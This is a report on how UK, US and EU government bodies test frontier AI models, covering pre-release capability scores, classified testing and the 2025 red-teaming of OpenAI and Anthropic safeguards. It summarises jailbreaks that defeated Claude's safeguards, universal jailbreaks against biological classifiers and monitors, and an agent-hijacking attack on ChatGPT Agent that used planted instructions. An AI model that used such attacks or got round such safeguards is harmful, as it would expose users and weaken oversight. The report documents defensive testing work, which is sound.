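# Government testing of frontier AI models: the UK and US institutes, the EU AI Office and classified tests

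## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what they test

Government testing of frontier AI models began in 2023. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build these models run their own tests and report them in a system card, a document released with the model. Outsiders had little way to check those reports, and several governments have since built teams that test the models themselves. These teams mostly want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and whether the safeguards against such help work. Each structured test of this sort is called an evaluation, and one done before the public can use the model is a pre-release test ("pre-deployment" in official papers).

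The three most important bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office. The British and American bodies test what developers agree to show them, while the AI Office works under a binding law.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It is part of the civil service and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when ministers renamed it and narrowed its remit, saying it would focus on serious risks relevant to security and would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

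The testing seems to have changed little since the institute was renamed. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, lists four areas of work: misuse of models for chemical, biological or hacking attacks; effects on society, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs; the ability to act for long stretches without human direction; and the strength of safeguards. Ten months after the renaming, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covered nearly the same areas, with "human influence" replacing the broader heading about society. It also described the institute's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence science agencies.

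The institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that, meant only to keep current operations going. In October 2026, the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the same four years, that would raise the yearly budget by half.

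The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) makes this point while praising the institute's record. A committee of MPs came to a similar view in November 2026. It listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards and asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

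Under the MPs' proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to pause training or forbid a release. An advantage of this split is that a company may well show more to a tester that cannot punish it. For now, the government only asks companies to cooperate. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued after a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

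### The US centre at NIST

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was to stay within NIST (NIST, 2025).

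The next change of name was unrelated to testing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered all departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some departments and agencies have yet to follow the order. This report uses the name CAISI for all periods.

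In May 2025, Lutnick described an office where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, and said "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, remains consistent with that approach. CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

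CAISI, a small office that examines American models for danger, also has two duties with no obvious British equivalent. It assesses the AI systems of adversary countries, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article also reports that the centre had no permanent director and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The ratio fits UK AISI's planned £60 million a year at roughly $1.30 to the pound, so it leaves out the Treasury's new money, and the gap will probably widen soon.

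CAISI also has little basis in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into statute and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but it would not by itself oblige any developer to hand over a model, so the centre could still depend on voluntary agreements.

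### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in January 2024. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It also allows the Office to evaluate a model even if the provider does not volunteer it. Companies can be fined for obstructing the AI Office, whereas turning down UK AISI loses them some goodwill.

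### Capability tests and safeguards tests

All three bodies need to measure two things about a model, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. A capability test measures what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software or correcting a failed laboratory procedure. A safeguards test measures how well the protections around the model work. Some protections are part of the model, because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate from it, and the most important of these is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past all these protections.

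The two measurements can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks that a criminal hacker might want done. The version meant for the public refuses 80, a classifier blocks another 14, and the model completes 4 of the remaining 6. Without the trained refusals and the classifier, the model completes 70. A weaker model with no safeguards also completes 4, because that is the best it can do. If testers looked only at the public versions, the two models would seem equally harmless. But if somebody then posts a jailbreak online that defeats the stronger model's safeguards on half the tasks, its score rises to about 35, while the weaker model's stays at 4.

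This is why testers ask developers for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. In its account of its first year, UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual training to avoid harm, alongside the version that the public will get. It also asks to be able to turn the remaining safeguards on and off, and for access to fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen set of tasks. Without these, testers have to break the safeguards before they can measure the capabilities behind them, and a low score may only mean that they ran out of time. A government can also use the helpful-only result to judge how much safety depends on the safeguards. For the weaker model in the example, a classifier that let some harmful content through would hardly matter, but the stronger model needs a very good one.

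Removing the safeguards still does not show everything a model can do. Results also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, fine-tuning, or "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools such as internet access and lets it work through many steps. UK AISI acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before its results came near what a determined and well-resourced attacker could get. A capability score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. Scores also come out too high when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

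Capability tests vary widely in cost. The cheapest are automated question sets. Experts write a marking guide, another AI model marks the answers, and human markers check that its grades agree with theirs. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal. For hacking, the usual format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. In red teaming, specialists spend hours with the model and try to get it to help with a particular crime or to reach some broad goal. The most expensive form is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. It comes closest to measuring what governments care about, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

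UK AISI aimed to use these methods in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying or surprising result would trigger one to two weeks of closer work by hand, and a large jump in ability could lead to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A developer about to release a model may not want to wait that long. To reduce the delay somewhat, the testers write and review their experiments and outline the report before the model arrives. They were also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar enough to the final one, though nobody had settled how similar it needed to be.

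The institute also declined to treat its tests as safety certificates, because it judged the science too new for an outside evaluator to say confidently that a system is safe.

### Three kinds of secret

Testers of frontier models have to keep secrets that belong to different people, and the rules for one kind of secret can make it harder to keep another.

Testing a model before release gives governments access to company secrets, which may include the model's abilities, the methods behind it and the fact that it exists. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists of members, lets each group see only what it needs, and has specialists regularly attack its systems to find weaknesses. It also gives each major AI company a code name and each pre-release test another, so that a message sent outside the testing team by mistake reveals less.

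To judge whether a model could help a terrorist, testers need to know which steps in making a weapon are hard and what hostile groups are trying to do. The institute says this kind of detailed work often requires highly sensitive information about ways of causing harm and the people who might use them. Some of this information is classified material from the government, which the law restricts to people with a security clearance. Most AI company employees have no clearance, so they may not be able to see the questions their own model got wrong.

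Running a test can also leak its questions, because a developer that records every prompt will have a copy of them and could train its next model on them. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. In the United States, NIST gives CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. CAISI works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which hold the classified knowledge.

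Testing can produce dangerous information that has to be kept secret, such as a working jailbreak or a transcript in which a model correctly fixes a flawed method for growing a pathogen. Testers who fine-tune a model or remove its refusals may end up with a more dangerous model than the one they received, and they have to guard that too. The developer generally needs the details to fix the fault, but the public usually gets only a summary, because some people would misuse the details. Even telling the developer can be difficult. After its first year, UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

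The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed had suddenly stopped appearing. CAISI does still publish guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about how to run uplift studies, but the findings about models are missing. The centre had published such findings before, so the need to protect dangerous details does not obviously explain the change. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is classification, a developer's wishes, a shortage of staff or politics.

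### The international network

These institutes also compare methods across borders through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American centre and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within a year.

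CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that month. NIST describes the American contribution alongside aims such as reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, but the points of agreement were technical and fairly modest. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before building it, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report the uncertainty in their results. They also agreed that evaluators should check how models behave in different languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

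Repeatable tests require detail that can be dangerous to publish, since a full description of how testers drew out a harmful ability also tells everyone else how to do it. Members left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. They met again in Seoul in July 2026. By then, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network had completed its first guidance document on best practice.

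## Tests before release by agreement, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 onwards

Voluntary testing before release dates from an agreement reached at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. It first published detailed results from such a test in November 2024, jointly with the US institute, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the two reports still show in detail what a voluntary test involves.

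### The agreements of 2024

The joint tests depended on two kinds of agreement. The first was between the governments, which agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. They would also share information as far as laws, regulations and contracts allowed. A developer that shows one institute an unreleased model can therefore presumably use a contract to stop it from telling the other.

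The second layer of agreements was between CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the developers. NIST's announcement of 29 August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, sets out the main terms. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and providing for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. Together, the two layers allowed the institutes to go further than the April memorandum had promised and jointly test unreleased models.

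The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but companies had some reason to sign them. California's legislators were due to vote on a broad AI bill as early as that same week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024), and companies can point to a working voluntary scheme when lawmakers propose a compulsory one.

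### What access the testers had

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results 13 days later. In both cases the developer saw initial findings before the release. The reports on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) mention only "a limited period of access" and don't give the number of days the testers had.

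The testers had different kinds of access to the two models. For Claude, they had a pre-release version with its built-in safeguards, and CAISI also had a helpful-only version. The report records only one use of the helpful-only version: CAISI had it grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to read the worst of them. For o1, the testers had an early version without all the protections planned for the public release. It often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests.

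Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings. They tested both models on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They compared the results with those of models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the o1 test, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison. A new model that does no better than these adds little danger, even if its absolute score is high.

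Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. Software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps taken so far. The model replied with its next action, and the software carried it out in a virtual computer and added the result to the record for the next round. In CAISI's hacking tests, an attempt failed if the model had not found the answer after 100 messages.

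### Scores

In the hacking tests, both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it has not. This measure is generous, since a model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would be counted as solving the challenge about 65% of the time. The other rows in the table give average results for single attempts.

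| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
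| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

**Hacking.** CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. The fastest human team's time on each challenge gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The model o1 solved 18 challenges, and the best reference models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

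UK AISI had 47 challenges of its own, 15 of them from a public competition. Experts had written the other 32 privately, partly to reduce the risk that they had appeared in a model's training data. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it would take. A "technical non-expert" has some technical skill but knows little about security, as a software engineer might, and an "apprentice" has worked in security for one to three years. The upgraded Claude solved nearly all the non-expert challenges, about a third of the apprentice ones and none of the three harder ones. The summary of the second report gives 46% for o1 at the apprentice level, but the results section and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

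UK AISI also tested how much human help Claude would need to finish some challenges it had failed. In one, a practitioner-to-expert task with three flaws to exploit, Claude consistently spotted two but could not exploit the cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. In another, the testers gave it the right strategy and the skeleton of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. These trials are better evidence than the percentages of what an unskilled criminal could have done with the model at the time, because such a person would have had no expert to supply the hints.

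**Biology.** CAISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as reading DNA sequences or finding the fault in a procedure. It compared the models' scores with those of PhD-level biologists who had answered the same questions. Claude scored well below the experts on planning gene cloning, troubleshooting procedures and reading figures, about the same on tables, and slightly higher on DNA and protein sequences when it had programming tools. On the cloning questions, o1 with tools matched the experts only when CAISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

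Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because the model may find the answer by ruling out the wrong options. For o1, CAISI therefore turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended ones, and the scores of o1 and most of the other models fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, for example 380 where the answer was 379. An automatic marker counts these as failures, but such small errors might not matter much in a laboratory.

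The questions tested ordinary research skills and avoided knowledge of weapons, so CAISI could not say from the results how dangerous the models were. It called for uplift studies with real laboratory work. UK AISI also ran biology tests but published none of its findings for either model.

**Software and AI development.** Governments care about this area partly because a model that cannot itself cause much harm might help somebody build one that can. CAISI gave each model a set of machine-learning systems to improve and put the results on a common scale:

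score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

A score of 0% meant the model had improved nothing, and 100% meant it had matched the best human entry on a public leaderboard. Claude averaged 57%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Its predecessor averaged 46%, with a standard error of about 5 points, though the report's summary gives its average as 48%. CAISI did not consider the difference between the two models statistically significant.

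UK AISI's software tests suggest that testing an unfinished model can distort the results considerably. One group of tasks included deliberately faulty tools, and the model had to notice the fault and still answer correctly. On single attempts, o1 scored 24%, while o1-preview scored 73%. The o1 model that AISI tested was an early version that had trouble using tools, which may explain much of this gap. These tasks probably lowered o1's average score for software engineering.

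**Safeguards.** Only Claude went through these tests, and it did badly against jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, 98% of its answers to CAISI's harmful requests received the lowest mark for helpfulness. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half the answers received one of the top two marks out of five. Two of the jailbreaks were public methods that CAISI copied or slightly altered, and the other two came from UK AISI.

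UK AISI reused a jailbreak that it had tuned on the previous Claude. On one set of harmful questions, the new version complied 78% of the time on the first try and with 98% of the questions within five tries. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so the institute also tested the model on hard but harmless science questions. Accuracy was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Neither institute published the details of its jailbreaks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* added that built-in safeguards are not a developer's only defence, so the result could not by itself establish how risky the model was.

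### How firm the results were

The second report incidentally provides a check on the first, because the institutes tested the upgraded Claude again as a reference model for o1. Its score on the 40 public hacking challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. Its score at UK AISI's apprentice level rose from 36% to 46%, probably also a difference of one challenge, since the level had only 14 challenges the first time and 13 the second.

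The machine-learning scores changed much more. The upgraded Claude's score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and its predecessor's from 46% to 30%, even though CAISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100 per attempt. The December averages omit one of the nine tasks, but dropping it from the November averages as well barely changes them. Under the same conditions in December, the upgraded Claude scored one point higher than o1, which got 48%, whereas comparing Claude's November score with o1's December score would suggest a nine-point lead.

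The standard errors allow for some of this. In the o1 test, they were about 8 points for each model on the 40 hacking challenges, nearly as large as o1's 10-point lead. But they mainly show how much a score might change with a different choice of tasks. The testers noted that they do not cover changes in the agent's design, and the machine-learning scores suggest that the uncertainty from those changes can be at least as large.

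The testers stated several other limits. In the first test, they tuned their agents mostly for Claude, which could have favoured it over OpenAI's models. They spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would cost, so a user who spent more might get more out of the models. UK AISI used only one agent design to test hacking and wrote that, in the time it had, it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. In both reports, the testers also warned that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release.

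In the o1 test, specialists from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks read transcripts of the models' hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The developers said little about the tests in their own documents. OpenAI's system card for o1 noted that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model but that the results were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test alongside the company's own evaluations for biological, hacking and autonomy risks. Readers could not compare the government's findings on o1 with OpenAI's until the institutes published their report, and the two documents covered different tasks and different versions of the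 model.

### The agreements of May 2026

For 20 months, CAISI's announced agreements to test models before release covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead reports that the three newly announced companies renegotiated. NIST's wording fits Anthropic and OpenAI better, since their agreements had been public since 2024.

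The 2024 agreements were about "AI safety research", while the newly announced ones are about national security testing and allow CAISI to test models in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Developers now often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which makes a low capability score easier to trust. NIST also said the work is meant to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI, a purpose it did not mention in 2024.

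CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading models still unreleased. The figure also covers tests after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested before release. It is still far more than the two joint tests of 2024, and it suggests that such testing had become routine for at least some developers.

Microsoft signed with both governments on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American agreement as joint work on methods for provoking failures and misuse in AI systems, with shared datasets and procedures. The British agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, plus research on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. UK AISI had also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with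 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs in February 2026. UK AISI's agreements thus cover more than the hacking and weapons risks that take up most of the American announcement.

Industry groups welcomed the American agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place for this work and that the federal government should lead it. He also praised the work's voluntary basis.

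On 11 May, Courtney Rozen of Reuters found that the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error page. The link later sent readers to CAISI's general website.

### What the published terms leave out

The governments' press releases and summaries about these agreements omit several points that determine how useful a test is.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The institutes therefore published their 2024 reports by choice and could have chosen not to. The 2026 announcement does not promise publication either. This helps explain how CAISI could later stop publishing its findings about models, as the Associated Press reported, without breaking any stated commitment.

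The American memoranda of 2024 provide for access to models before and after release, but the published terms do not cover whether a government may keep a copy of a model after testing, how long it may keep using a version without safeguards, or who must delete what. Such a version of a strong model is dangerous in the wrong hands, so a developer would want firm rules on these points, and the signed texts may well contain them.

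The published terms also set no minimum number of days for a test and don't define a "major new model". A company could send its model two days before release and still claim to have kept its word, though the testers could do little beyond their quickest automated tests. It could also decide that an update was too small to count. That would matter because a model can improve without a new name, as with the upgraded Claude, which UK AISI found somewhat better at hacking. The agreements bind only the developers that sign them, and the Congressional Research Service counted the absence of some frontier companies among the weaknesses of the earlier agreements.

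The published terms also give the testers no right to delay a release. Both institutes found that simple jailbreaks defeated the upgraded Claude's safeguards and told Anthropic before the launch, but Anthropic released the model anyway. The decision was Anthropic's alone, and it may have been reasonable, because the institutes also found Claude's dangerous abilities fairly modest in the same tests, and other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The American agreements rely on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides how far a test changes its product.

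## Government tests of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The two institutes wrote a report at the end of each joint test in 2024. In 2025 they also helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards. Government testers attacked a company's safeguards, the company fixed the weaknesses they found, and the testers attacked again.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work on 12 September 2025, and the governments left most of the reporting to them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post published the same day, gave the institute's two aims as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems. It referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings, as did NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice published two weeks later.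 Almost everything the public knows about the weaknesses that government testers found that year therefore comes from the companies whose systems were tested. The 2025 accounts describe much deeper access than the 2024 report on Claude, which gave success rates for jailbreaks, but they contain fewer numbers.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It browses the web, runs code and acts for its user on websites where the user has logged in, so an attacker who took control of it could do a lot of damage without asking the model a harmful question.

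According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security used early access to learn how an OpenAI agent worked, then attacked the released version. The team found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites.

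CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The team had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

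The repair was fast, but CAISI was by then attacking a product already on sale, so the flaws had probably been open since the launch. OpenAI dates the work to July, which would mean they were open for a couple of weeks at most. OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had found them.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk rules, meaning that the model might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on safeguards, which its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, checked whether each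 answer was safe to show. Reviewers and automated systems also looked for people using the agent to create a biological threat and banned their accounts.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team, which included specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity, met with OpenAI's team about once a week. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get dangerous answers to a wide range of questions. OpenAI worried most about these because it expected a person trying to make a weapon to need the model's help over weeks or months.

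The testers had access to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning the monitor writes before reaching a verdict. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could study others separately, built special configurations in response to their findings, and turned off account bans. The news site CyberScoop reported that the two companies also gave the institutes access to their training data, though neither company lists this in its own description of the testing.

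Over four rounds of attack and repair, starting with the older o3 model, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. In its September account, which extends through GPT-5, OpenAI mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some attacks got past the monitors, while others used gaps in the product's setup that let harmful material through without triggering any check. OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. It did not publish repair times for any of these.

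OpenAI supplied the harmful queries for these tests, so the testers were looking for new ways to reach dangers the company had already identified, and they would probably have missed any danger not on its list. Patching seven attacks is also little evidence that no others exist. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that people might discover previously unknown universal jailbreaks, and it planned to send the updated system back to the testers.

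OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warning flags, so a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing the work. That conclusion depends on the bans, which UK AISI's testers did not face. OpenAI checked them separately by sending two days of its other red-teamers' traffic through the normal review. The review put every tester active in those two days in the high-risk queue, and staff banned their accounts. A patient attacker might spread the work over many accounts. OpenAI had planned for this, but the two-day trial can't show how well the plan would work.

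### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work with both institutes. The institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued to find weaknesses after release.

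Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then strengthen it step by step against better defences. They also had the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on which requests to block. The classifiers' scores were perhaps the most useful information, because they showed how close a failed attempt had come, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal. The company kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases.

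Anthropic's early classifiers could fail when an attacker supplied false context, and they sometimes missed disguised harmful material. Anthropic patched the first problem and improved its detection for the second. One universal jailbreak was more serious because it exploited a design fault, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built software that improves a weak attack over repeated attempts. Shortly before September, this software had produced an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences.

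Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of weaknesses, how long the repairs and restructuring took, the number of testers, or the hours they spent.

### What governments added to other people's tests

ChatGPT Agent allows the best comparison between government and private testers because OpenAI reported on several groups that attacked it. FAR.AI is an AI safety research organisation.

| Testers | Access | Time | Reported result |
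|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (biology) | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal rules, the monitor's reasoning, no bans | Four rounds, starting in May | 7 universal attacks, all patched |
| CAISI (product security) | Early access, then the released product | July, hours unknown | 2 flaws, fixed in one business day |
| 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs (biology) | Pre-release web version | Hours unknown | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
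| FAR.AI (biology) | Details unknown | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial weaknesses |

UK AISI found seven complete attacks and FAR.AI found three partial ones, but FAR.AI had 40 hours, while UK AISI had weeks and could read the monitor's reasoning. The difference in results may reflect time and access as much as skill. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach. FAR.AI's main contribution was a more general warning that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

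Attackers of any kind add something that a company's own scores tend to miss. On hard prompts written by the PhD red-teamers, the model's training alone led to a safe answer about 88% of the time. On a different hard set, the monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content. If the two layers failed independently of each other, only about 2% of dangerous requests would get through both:

(1 − 0.88) × (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.02

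A universal jailbreak invalidates this calculation because one method repeatedly gets past both layers. A defence that performs very well on average can still fail completely against one person who has such a method.

OpenAI also ran a small uplift study. Contractors with a background in science or engineering, but not biology, took quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results don't rule out a modest one.

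CAISI's work is the clearest case of a government team finding something that others had missed. Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff had already tried to hijack ChatGPT Agent, but CAISI still found an attack that worked. The attack combined conventional software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and probably few teams have specialists in both.

It is harder to find evidence that the governments' knowledge of real threats made a difference. Anthropic credits the institutes with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might operate, and OpenAI praises their national security expertise. But the specific weaknesses the companies describe are all technical, and a talented private team might have found them. Knowledge of what hostile groups are trying to do would matter most in choosing the questions, and OpenAI chose them for the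 biological tests. Anthropic does say that the institutes challenged its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored models after release and how fast it could respond. Some of the institutes' help may also be impossible to publish.

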